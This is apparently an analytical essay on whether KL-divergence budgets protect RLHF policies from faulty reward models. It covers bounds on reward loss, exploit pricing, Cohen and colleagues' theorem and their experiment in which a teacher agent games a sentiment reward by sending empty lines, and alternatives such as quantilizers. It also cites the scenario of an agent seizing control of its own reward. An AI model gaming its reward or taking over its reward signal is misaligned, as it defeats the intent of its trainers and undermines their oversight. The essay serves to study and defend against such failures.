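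The formula doesn't depend on the optimizer. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't exceed the ceiling on gains, which depends only on how rewards are spread under the reference model, and the same holds for losses. Even a policy capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model would face the same limit, as long as its divergence stayed at K. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a related ceiling for soft best-of-n, which adds an adjustable temperature to best-of-n and reduces to the reference model at one extreme of that temperature.

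The limit also survives averaging over prompts, because every step of the proof works prompt by prompt with the same t. Take the earlier example of a policy that diverges by 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and nowhere else. On that one prompt the true reward could fall by 14σ, but the average over all hundred prompts could fall by only 0.14σ. Spreading the same average of one nat evenly would allow a fall of 1.41σ. (This is no comfort to whoever sends the hundredth prompt.)

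### From a limit on harm to a guaranteed gain

A limit that treats gains and losses alike doesn't show that training helps. Applying it to the proxy's error does, under stronger premises. Let e = r − r* be the amount by which the proxy overestimates a response, and suppose that e is sub-Gaussian under the reference model with scale s. Its average can then rise by at most s√(2K) during training, so

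$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{proxy gain} - s\sqrt{2K}.$$

Suppose the proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The penalized optimum then raises the proxy reward by √(2K). With s = 0.6, the true gain is at least 0.4√(2K). This lower bound always increases with divergence, from 0.8 at two nats to 1.8 at ten.

Real proxies can't all be like that, since gold scores in the experiments eventually fell while proxy scores kept rising. If the true reward falls back to its starting value, at least one of the premises is false. One might suspect the premise about the error, which nobody measures well on responses the reference model seldom writes. Mroueh explains the fall by assuming that the proxy overestimates more as the policy drifts. The ceiling on the true gain then becomes σ√(2K) minus a term proportional to a divergence. This resembles the best-of-n formula of Gao and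 colleagues, but the subtracted divergence is that of a different policy, the one that is optimal for the true reward.

Best-of-n has a simpler guarantee if the proxy is wrong by at most ε on every response. Errors can then lower the true reward by at most 2ε times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of responses. By Mroueh's formula, that distance is at most 0.78 for n = 16, so the true reward can fall by at most 1.56ε. The distance never exceeds 1, so the true reward cannot fall by more than 2ε for any n.

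### Rare disasters

The limit gives little protection when σ is large, and σ can be far larger than the standard deviation. Suppose nearly all of the reference model's responses are equally good, but one in a million does harm of size L. The standard deviation is then 0.001L. A policy that always gives the harmful response has a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and loses L. For the limit to hold for that policy, σ must be at least L/√27.6, or 0.19L, which is 190 times the standard deviation.

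With that σ, the permitted loss at two nats is 0.38L. That much caution is warranted, because a policy within two nats of this reference model can give the harmful response nearly 18% of the time. A trainer who estimated σ from a few thousand samples would probably see no harmful responses and conclude that the true reward could hardly change.

Knowing the range of the true reward doesn't help much. If the reward always lies between −M and M, then σ is at most M, and the limit becomes M√(2K). At K = 2 nats this equals 2M, the full width of the range, so the limit excludes nothing when K is 2 or more.

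If the tails are somewhat heavier than those of a normal distribution, a weaker limit still holds. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails lie between those of a normal and an exponential distribution, Mroueh proves a limit of σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures the extra heaviness. With c = σ, the permitted change at ten nats grows from 4.5σ to 14.5σ. If the tails are heavier than any exponential, no such limit exists, so the case for the budget depends on whether real reward errors have such tails.

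### The adversary inside a KL penalty

The second argument concerns the penalty λK. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as playing against an imaginary opponent who may lower or raise the reward of each response within a certain set. For a KL penalty, the opponent may subtract any error e that satisfies, on each prompt,

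$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\,e(x,y)/\lambda}\big] \le 1.$$

(The first e in this expression is the base of natural logarithms and e(x,y) is the error.)

The entropy inequality shows where the set comes from. With f = e(x,y)/λ, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e(x,y)] \le \lambda K + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\,e(x,y)/\lambda}\big].$$

For an error in the set, the last term is zero or negative, so the opponent can take away at most λK. The opponent can also take exactly that much, by choosing the error λ log(π/π_ref). Its average under the policy is λK by the definition of K, and the reference model's average of π/π_ref is 1, so it lies on the edge of the set. The penalty is therefore equal to the worst damage that any error in the set can do:

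$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda K = \min_{e \,\in\, \text{set}} \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - e].$$

If the proxy's actual error lies in the set, the policy's true reward is at least its penalized proxy reward. This holds for any policy, including one that is not fully optimized. A trainer can estimate the penalized reward from the training logs.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the set with two actions that have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. With a reference policy that picks each half the time and λ = 1, the optimal policy picks the better action 57% of the time. The opponent's best reply lowers the better action's reward by 0.14 and raises the worse one's by 0.16, which leaves both at 0.96, so no other policy could do better. At λ = 0.1 the policy picks the better action 95% of the time and the opponent can lower that action's reward by only 0.06, so a weaker penalty protects against smaller errors.

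The opponent had to raise one reward to lower the other. An average of exponentials can stay at or below 1 only if the average error under the reference model is zero or negative, so overestimates in one place need underestimates elsewhere. The same tradeoff appears in a small grid world, where the agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the worst-case opponent lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the rewards for moving towards the water. Agents with a stronger penalty could withstand larger changes of this kind, but their regularized objective had a lower value.

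### The price of an exploit

The penalty also sets a price on each exploit. Suppose that a group of responses fools the proxy, and that the reference model produces one of them with probability q. A policy that gives only those responses has a divergence of log(1/q) and pays a penalty of λ log(1/q). The exploit is therefore unattractive until the proxy overestimates it by about

$$\lambda \log(1/q).$$

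With λ = 0.1 and q = one in a million, the price is 1.38. If all other responses have a proxy reward of zero, and the exploit is truly no better than they are, the exact solution of the penalized problem gives these probabilities:

| Overestimate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.38 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exploit | 0.015% | 2.2% | 14% | 50% | 90% | 99.8% |

As the overestimate grows from 1.0 to 2.0, the exploit abruptly goes from rare to almost all of what the policy does. An exploit that is truly worse than the other responses needs a larger overestimate to become this common, because the overestimate must first offset the difference.

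Good ordinary responses also raise the proxy score the exploit needs, since it has to compete with them. If the proxy scores of ordinary responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the required score at λ = 0.1 rises by 0.45, to 1.83.

The penalty for an exploit is proportional to λ but grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. Making a one-in-a-million exploit a thousand times rarer raises the penalty from 1.38 to 2.07, while doubling λ raises it to 2.76. This may help explain the results of Coste and colleagues, who needed λ = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization with a single proxy. At that setting, the penalty for a one-in-a-million exploit is 2.8 units of proxy reward, compared with only 0.14 at λ = 0.01, which gave them the best final reward.

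### The closest match to an epsilon-ball

The duality is the result about divergence penalties that comes closest to robustness inside an epsilon-ball. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the worst change to a picture within the ball, and the KL penalty prepares a policy for the worst change to the reward within the set. The policy is therefore the defender here, although it was the attacker in the earlier comparison. The imaginary opponent changes the reward, and λ corresponds to epsilon. Both kinds of robustness have a drawback, since adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures and a larger λ lowers proxy reward, some of which would have been real reward.

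The set has a sensible shape for this purpose because it allows larger overestimates on rarer responses, where the reward model had the least training data. But nobody chose the set by studying reward models. It follows from λ, which trainers usually tune for performance, whereas researchers pick epsilon so that every image in the ball still looks the same to a person.

Outside the set, the true reward can fall below the penalized proxy reward. The entropy inequality limits this shortfall to λ times the logarithm of the average that was supposed to stay below 1. If the proxy overestimates the one-in-a-million exploit by 3 and is accurate everywhere else, and λ = 0.1, the average is about 10.7 million. The shortfall is then up to 1.62, which is the overestimate minus the penalty of about 1.38 for always choosing the exploit. Strictly, any overestimate puts this proxy outside the set, because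 no underestimates offset it, but the shortfall is at most 0.07 until the overestimate exceeds that penalty. Overestimates have no upper limit, so the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

### Uncertain rewards in 2026

The opponent in the duality accounts for how rare each response is but not for how reliable its score is. Two papers from 2026 account for the reward model's uncertainty by using distributionally robust optimization, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across many plausible probability distributions.

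*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a reward model that gives each response a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single score. An opponent may replace that distribution with a worse one, and pays c times the KL divergence between the two. This is a penalty on the opponent and not a fixed ball. The worst case works out to

$$\tilde r = -c\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/c}\big],$$

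where the average runs over the possible rewards. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, this is μ − v/(2c), so the policy trains on a score that falls as uncertainty grows.

The formula includes, as special cases, the cautious rules that Coste and colleagues used to combine five proxies. A very large c gives the average, and a c near zero gives the lowest score. When the scores are normally distributed, the formula subtracts a multiple of their variance from the average. Suppose eight out of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6. The worst-case score is 0.57 at c = 10, 0.18 at c = 1 and −0.84 at c = 0.1. At c = 0.1 the variance rule would give −2.6, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores, so this rule can be too cautious when the models split into groups that disagree.

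This discount raises the average score an exploit needs to become attractive. If c and λ are both 0.1 and the exploit's reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the discount is 1.25, so the one-in-a-million exploit needs an average score of 2.63 instead of 1.38. The two coefficients can differ, though *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* sets them equal for simplicity. The protection also depends on the reward model being uncertain where it is wrong. Standard reward models give only one score, with no measure of uncertainty, and the discount vanishes when the members of an ensemble share a mistake and agree on the wrong score.

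A worst-case guarantee can also come with a worse model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the opponent change a prompt's rewards by a fixed total amount, however likely the responses are. They trained a half-billion-parameter policy and measured its highest score on a separate reward model. Standard worst-case optimization reached 0.79, well below ordinary PPO at 1.20. The opponent can apply the whole change to the policy's most likely response, so this optimization spreads the policy's probability over many responses, good and bad. The paper's own method, which compares each policy with the best one available under the same changed reward, reached 1.43. The result for standard worst-case optimization doesn't carry over directly to the KL penalty, whose opponent faces a different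 limit.

### Whether anyone can check the premises

Wang and colleagues also state the main objection to the safeguard view. They call KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but doesn't repair the proxy. Their guarantees depend on the size of the proxy's error and on coverage, meaning how well the reward model's training data represent the policy's responses. Knowing both would already put a trainer in a strong position, but a trainer who knows neither can't tell whether the guarantees apply.

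The KL results also require a trustworthy reference model. The penalty limits changes from that model, so it preserves the model's flaws and protects only against exploits the model rarely produces. If the reference model gives the exploit once in a hundred responses, the penalty at λ = 0.1 falls to 0.46. A reference model learned from human text may also give an exploit a higher probability than the people it imitates would.

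Defenders can reply that trainers can test the reference model before training begins. If reviewers look at a million of its responses and find no exploit, they can be 95% confident that q is below about three in a million, which makes the penalty at least 1.27 when λ = 0.1. This takes a lot of reviewing and works only if the reviewers can recognize an exploit. The bound on q is also an average over prompts, so an exploit that appears on only one prompt in a thousand could be a thousand times more likely on that prompt than on average.

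The size of the error is harder to measure, but trainers can limit how much the proxy reward overrates a response. If they clip the proxy reward to a range of width 1, then at λ = 0.1 the penalized optimum can't make any response more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The one-in-a-million exploit then has a probability of at most 2.2%, however high its unclipped reward. Later rounds of human comparisons can also correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit. But clipping doesn't make the exploited responses any less bad, and a 2.2% chance of a disastrous response may still be far too high.

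## The view that the budget only delays exploitation

A divergence budget limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, but it doesn't change the reward model. The reward model overrates the same responses after training as before, so critics conclude that the budget only delays exploitation. The simplest version of this argument relies on the measured overoptimization curves. A more troubling version is that the reference model may be far more likely to behave badly than the people it imitates.

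### Stopping early on the same curve

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. Suppose that true reward peaks at 8 nats and training stops at 6. The resulting policy is good, but true reward still falls beyond 8 nats, so a later project that trains against the same reward model with a budget of 20 nats will run into the exploits that the first project avoided. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" because the reward comes from a learned model. If that is right, a budget only determines when exploitation begins.

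A cap doesn't fully prevent an exploit either. Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a thousand responses. A policy that used it in every response would diverge from the reference by 6.9 nats, so a cap of 6 nats forbids that. But a policy can use the exploit in 91% of its responses without exceeding 6 nats, and in 53% without exceeding 3. Tightening the cap lowers how often the policy can use the exploit, but only a cap of zero guarantees that the exploit is no more common than in the reference model.

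*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) infers that penalized runs must have learned a different policy from runs that stopped early, because the penalized runs have higher proxy reward. Two policies with the same average gold score could still make different kinds of mistakes. Stopping at a KL threshold is also an implicit form of KL regularization, so the comparison with early stopping doesn't show that the penalty is worthless.

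Defenders of the budget can reply that an epsilon-ball doesn't repair a classifier either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites DensePure, a leading defence in 2022, which provably kept the correct label on 77.8% of ImageNet pictures under any perturbation of a certain small size. At three times that size, the figure fell to 54.6%. The classifier has the same flaws in both cases, but the result for small perturbations is still true and useful. Claims based on a divergence budget likewise concern the policies inside it. Trainers set a budget to stop before the peak, and users of the released model never use the policies further along the curve.

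This reply works against the simple argument, provided the developer knows roughly where the peak is and stops there. For a developer who plans to keep optimizing against the same reward model, a delay is useful only if somebody repairs the model in the meantime. FAR.AI was not optimistic about this in 2023. It subjectively estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. Greater skill does not always make a system robust. KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level, but an adversary trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo beat it in 97% of games.

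Other methods can apparently let the policy move further before the gold reward declines. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a KL penalty with BSPO, a method that estimates which responses the reward model's training data cover. With the KL penalty, the gold reward kept rising only near the initial policy, while BSPO avoided overoptimization at larger divergences. According to the paper, this is because the region within a given KL distance doesn't match the region where the reward model is valid. A trainer who relies on distance alone therefore has to stop at the nearest point where the reward model fails, even if the model remains accurate much further away in other directions.

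### Closeness to an imitator

Ideally, the reference model would be a policy that people already trust, such as the behaviour of a careful person. In practice, it is a language model trained to predict what people write. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a policy that stays close to this imitator also stays close to how people behave.

A policy can match an imitator exactly and still diverge infinitely from the trusted behavior being imitated. For example, suppose the trusted coin never lands heads, and the imitator has learned a coin that lands heads once in a hundred tosses. The imitation is good by the usual measure, because the divergence from the trusted coin to the imitator is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Now let the policy be an exact copy of the imitator. The divergence from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the policy to the trusted coin is infinite,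 because the policy sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does.

Although the divergence here is infinite, the copy still lands heads only 1% of the time. The danger comes when the proxy rewards heads, because the policy can then land heads 36% of the time with a budget of one nat and every time with a budget of 4.6 nats.

The two divergences run in opposite directions. Imitation training penalizes the imitator for giving low probability to things people do, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to things people never do. Reinforcement learning can then find those things and make them much more likely. If trainers could measure the policy's divergence from the trusted people directly, any finite budget would forbid heads altogether, but they can only measure its divergence from the imitator.

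### Simple behaviour in new situations

Cohen and colleagues argue that the wasted probability is a particular problem for simple behaviour in situations the imitator has never seen. Their theorem concerns an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction that no real computer can run. The imitator assigns every computer program that could generate the demonstrators' actions a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program one bit shorter starts with twice the weight. Programs that predict the observed actions well gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

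The agent lives one long life, a sequence of actions and observations in which trusted people chose the early actions. It maximizes a utility function U, which in reinforcement learning just adds up the rewards. Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now, and let v be any utility below the best that the agent could expect. Theorem 1 states that some policy achieves an expected utility above v while its divergence from the imitator, over the whole period that U covers, satisfies

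$$K < \big[\,C(U) + C(E) + C(v\,\xi) + c\,\big]\log 2.$$

C stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes whatever is in the parentheses. The symbol ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and c is a constant. Multiplying by log 2 converts bits to nats. (The published theorem divides by log 2, which gives a looser limit, but the last step of the proof supports the tighter one.)

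Once a new and easily described event has happened, a policy can get nearly the maximum reward with a limited increase in divergence, no matter how well the demonstrators behaved. The first term is small because a program that adds up rewards is short. The third term is harder to interpret. The program uses it to decide when to stop searching for a good policy, and a suitable choice of v may make it small, perhaps with some loss of reward. The constant covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. It doesn't depend on the event, its timing or the agent's lifespan.

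The proof pairs every program in the imitator's collection with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, then switches to a policy with utility above v. If Δ is the sum in the brackets, the twin is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Data from before E can't change that ratio, because both programs predict it identically. Across the whole collection, the twins therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens. The imitator then gives whatever the reward-maximizing policy does next at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the policy gives it. The logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the imitator's therefore can't exceed Δ log 2, which is the limit in the theorem.

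Suppose Δ were 20 bits, which is unrealistically small but makes the arithmetic easy. The imitator would give the twins about a millionth of the weight, and switching to act like them would add at most 13.9 nats of divergence. A policy that always produces a one-in-a-million response has about the same divergence, but here that amount covers everything the agent does after the switch. As the agent acts like the twins, the imitator gives them more weight and assigns more probability to similar actions, so continuing adds very little divergence.

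The agent can also wait. Divergence adds up over time, so a policy that copies the imitator exactly until a suitable event occurs will still have its whole budget. This undermines the proposal to check the reference model by reviewing a million of its responses before training. The twins behave normally until E happens, so ordinary samples would not reveal them.

The theorem is compatible with the limit of σ√(2K) on lost true reward. It gives a reason why σ, the spread of true reward under the reference model, might be large in new situations even when the demonstrators never did anything harmful. The theorem doesn't prove that near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that claim from earlier work, and their main example is an agent that takes control of its own reward and permanently sets it to the maximum. If some harmless policy could earn nearly as much reward, the theorem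 would be less alarming.

### Why more data barely helps

The limit in the theorem has no term for the amount of training data, even though a larger training set ought to make the imitator more like the people it imitates, and so make a larger budget safe. More data can only reduce the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, so that the simplest one left takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event of someone's last month with that of their second month of life.

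They prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, including log t and log log t. The proof treats the arrival of any future time step as an unprecedented event and relies on the fact that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A typical 100-digit number takes about 330 bits to write down, while "ten to the power of 99" takes a few symbols. However many steps the agent has taken, there is always a later step with a short description.

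But that step may lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, and the proposition doesn't specify how soon a simple new event will occur. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This example shows that new situations keep occurring, but not that they are simple in the theorem's sense. An odd arrangement of cones and lorries might take a long program to recognize.

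### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a base model trained only to predict text, to simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment model scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens (short pieces of text). Mixtral also served as the reference model for the teacher.

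The researchers first tried the usual constant penalty for divergence on each token. The penalty was too small to matter once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and when they raised it enough to stop the strategy, the agent learned nothing. They then switched to a hard limit on divergence per episode. For each token, the network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the software blended the network's next-token distribution with Mixtral's to match that amount. Training ran for 6 million steps, with the budget rising slowly from zero to either 10 or 20 nats per episode.

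With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to send empty lines. The student then gave empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agent collected a reward for every reply, so short replies let it fit more rewards into an episode. It also switched from double to single spacing to make room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or make silence certain, but it used nearly all of that budget to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

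Most of the divergence penalty came from the first few replies. After several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted another, so the agent could continue with almost no further penalty. The same thing happens in the proof of Theorem 1, where the policy incurs a penalty for switching and the imitator's predictions then adapt to the new pattern.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. These are the percentages of comparisons won by the less optimized model of each pair:

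| Less optimized v. more optimized | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral v. 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral v. 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The 95% margins of error are about five percentage points or less, so chance in the choice of transcripts can't explain the result. Chance in training is harder to exclude, because the analysis used only three runs at each budget, 10 and 20 nats. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run because its agent had learned to get much less reward than the others, which was reasonable if the aim was to study well-optimized agents. GPT-3.5-turbo was also a weak judge, but it doesn't take much skill to recognize that a silent teacher is a bad one.

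Cohen and colleagues also use the experiment to argue that the agent had moved further from people than from Mixtral. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a rarity of one in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations collected for training would have a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If so, the agent's divergence from the people behind the data exceeds 10 nats. This is a guess about the data, and the argument is weaker for the 10-nat agent, which was only partly silent. Still, it is a plausible real case of the coin example, in which an imitator makes some behaviour likelier than the original did.

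### Total budgets and per-token budgets

A fixed budget did not become safer when episodes were lengthened, even though the average divergence per token fell. The researchers tested this by training the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Empty lines were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent. Once an agent had used the divergence needed to switch to silence, a longer episode only gave it more time to stay silent.

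Policies with the same average divergence per token can also behave differently. Ten nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 tokens both come to 0.039 nats per token, but only the agent with 20 nats could make silence nearly certain. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise trainers to think in terms of total divergence.

The advice matters more as outputs get longer. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a total divergence of 5 nats, while a 100,000-token task has 1,000 nats. A total of 5 nats is too small to allow many rare behaviours. But 1,000 nats would allow a switch with a description length of about 1,440 bits in Theorem 1, which may well be enough for a short search program. A fixed allowance per token therefore limits the policy less as tasks get longer, even though the reported number stays the same.

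### How far the argument reaches

The theorem doesn't show that the budgets in the experiment were unsafe against a reward-maximizing agent. Twenty nats is only 29 bits, too few for any ordinary programming language to express a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a description of the event. We don't know whether a real language model needs as many bits. It doesn't consist of weighted programs, and some complicated behaviours may take it few bits to produce because people wrote about them often.

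Theorem 1 also proves only that a suitable policy exists inside the budget. A training run would still have to find it, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. In their view, Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it should make people wary as real imitators become more careful. This argument is a reason for concern about future systems, but a trainer can't use it to determine which budget will fail.

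The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that reinforcement learning can find a simple pattern that the imitator doesn't rule out, and that maintaining the pattern uses little of the budget. But the theorem also relies on the claim that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple for a different reason, and Cohen and colleagues say they haven't verified that claim.

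The set-up probably also made silence unusually attractive. Adding up rewards over replies favours short exchanges, even when each reply is neutral. Mixtral wrote the student's lines at a very low temperature, which meant it nearly always chose the most likely next token, so a student who had fallen silent would tend to stay silent. A better reward would have removed this exploit. None of the agents did anything catastrophic, and a human supervisor would have noticed the problem at once.

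Even so, the result should worry anyone who treats a moderate divergence as proof of ordinary behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that researchers watch the KL divergence during training partly because a very large value can reveal a bug or a broken model. Watching for very large values might not catch an agent that ruins a conversation with a divergence of 10 or 20 nats.

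### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep KL divergence but change the reference model. They keep it partly because a finite KL budget rules out any action to which the reference model gives zero probability. Their proposal builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which describes a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

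Suppose two plausible models remain and there are three possible actions. One model gives the actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The pessimistic imitator gives them 60%, 30% and 0%, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave both models equal weight would take the third action 5% of the time, and a trained policy could amplify that probability.

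The guarantee follows in one step. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Replacing the demonstrator with the imitator can then only increase the ratio inside the KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator}).$$

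A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, no finite budget lets the policy do it. The twins in the proof of Theorem 1 no longer make harmful actions possible, because the imitator uses the lowest probability its models assign, and the demonstrator's own model still assigns those actions zero.

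The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to stay in the plausible set. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for entering the set is below δ times the demonstrator's starting weight. Describing a person presumably takes a very long program, so that weight is tiny and the threshold must be even lower. The imitator must then keep a great many models in the set, and it will ask for help whenever they disagree.

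Requests for help do become rarer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed request probabilities over infinite time is finite. A probability that falls as one over the square root of the number of steps would satisfy this, and the agent would then ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. That might be acceptable for an agent that makes slow decisions with a person nearby, but it would be a serious burden for one that acts thousands of times an hour. In the worst case, the imitator gives every action zero probability and can only ask for help.

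The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of language models might approximate the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. If all its members overlook the same possibility, the ensemble would give false confidence, as reward models with a shared mistake do.

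People want advanced systems partly because those systems could reach ordinary goals by means no person would think of, such as a strange but effective drug design. A reference model that succeeded in excluding everything the demonstrators would never do would also exclude some of those means. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and aim for what they call "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

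## The view that KL divergence is the wrong measure

Other critics would replace KL divergence and keep the reference model, the reverse of what Cohen and colleagues propose. These critics think a budget can protect a policy from a faulty reward if it limits how much more likely a rare response can become. A KL budget limits this only weakly because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the increase, and the natural logarithm of a millionfold increase is only 13.8.

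The choice of measure matters for image attacks too. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving every value by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares) of 1.74. Turning one pixel from black to white produces a change of almost the same length, 1.73. A Euclidean budget of 1.75 allows both changes, while the usual cap of 8/255 on any single value allows only the first.

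### One rare response under three caps

Let w(y) be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is how many times likelier the policy makes a response. KL divergence is the policy's average of log w. The chi-squared divergence uses the average of w itself:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w(y)] - 1.$$

A stricter limit caps w for every response separately.

Suppose one response fools the proxy, and the reference model gives it probability q = one in a million. A trainer sets each cap at the value that best-of-n sampling reaches with n = 60,000. The cap on KL divergence is then 10.0 nats. The cap on chi-squared divergence is about 30,000, because the ratio of policy to reference probability averages n²/(2n−1) over the policy's responses. The cap on the largest ratio is n, or 60,000.

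The cheapest way to raise the response's probability to p is to shrink all other responses by a common factor. The KL cap then requires

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le 10.$$

At p = 0.76 the two terms are 10.29 and −0.34, which add up to 9.95, so the KL cap allows a probability of about 0.76. For chi-squared the condition is

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le 30{,}000.$$

The left side is nearly p²/q, so p can be at most √0.03, or about 0.17. The ratio cap allows p up to nq = 0.06. Best-of-60,000 would return the response with probability 1 − (1−q)ⁿ, or about 0.058, even if the proxy scored it above everything else.

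The measures differ even more at small budgets. This table gives the highest probability that each cap allows for the same one-in-a-million response:

| Cap set at the value for best-of-n | n = 2 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.1% | 17% | 48% | 76% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.058% | 0.27% | 2.2% | 17% |
| Largest ratio | 0.0002% | 0.0016% | 0.1% | 6% |

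A KL cap also does little to limit rare responses. If the response were ten thousand times rarer, the 10-nat cap would still allow it 46% of the time. The chi-squared cap would allow it 0.17% of the time, and the ratio cap 0.0006%.

A trainer could enforce the 6% limit with KL by lowering the cap to 0.6 nats. But if proxy rewards are normally distributed, that cap limits the gain in proxy reward to 1.1 standard deviations, while best-of-60,000 gains about 4.3. A KL cap low enough to rule out the exploit therefore also prevents most of the ordinary improvement.

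The stricter caps keep KL's guarantees, because KL never exceeds log(1 + χ²), which never exceeds the logarithm of the largest ratio. A chi-squared cap of 30,000 implies a KL divergence of at most 10.3 nats. The reverse doesn't hold, since a policy with a KL divergence of one nat can have a chi-squared divergence of 9,000. A chi-squared cap also excludes the policy that diverges by 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and averages one nat. Its chi-squared divergence on that prompt is at least e¹⁰⁰ − 1, which is enormous even when averaged over all the prompts.

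Penalties show the same contrast. Under a KL penalty, a response's odds grow exponentially with its score, while under a penalty of λχ², w grows only linearly. With λ = 0.1 and an overestimate of 2, the KL-penalized policy gave the one-in-a-million exploit 99.8% of the time. A chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient would make the exploit 11 times as likely, raising its probability to 0.0011%. The coefficients aren't in the same units, so a trainer would probably choose a smaller one for chi-squared. But even with a coefficient one-thirtieth as large, the exploit's probability would be only 0.03%.

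### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor designed a policy around the ratio cap. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's outputs by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top 1/n. Each output in that fraction becomes n times as likely as under the reference model, and the rest get zero probability. OpenAI's example of a policy that draws from the top 1% of responses is a quantilizer with n = 100. No policy with the same ratio cap has a higher expected proxy reward, because the quantilizer gives the best-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows.

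Its guarantee takes one line. Let h(y) be the harm done by a response, which is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,h] \le n\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h].$$

If the reference model averages one unit of harm per million responses, a quantilizer with n = 100 averages at most one unit per ten thousand. The trainer doesn't need to know which responses the proxy overrates or how the harm is distributed. The guarantee also covers best-of-n, which has the same ratio cap.

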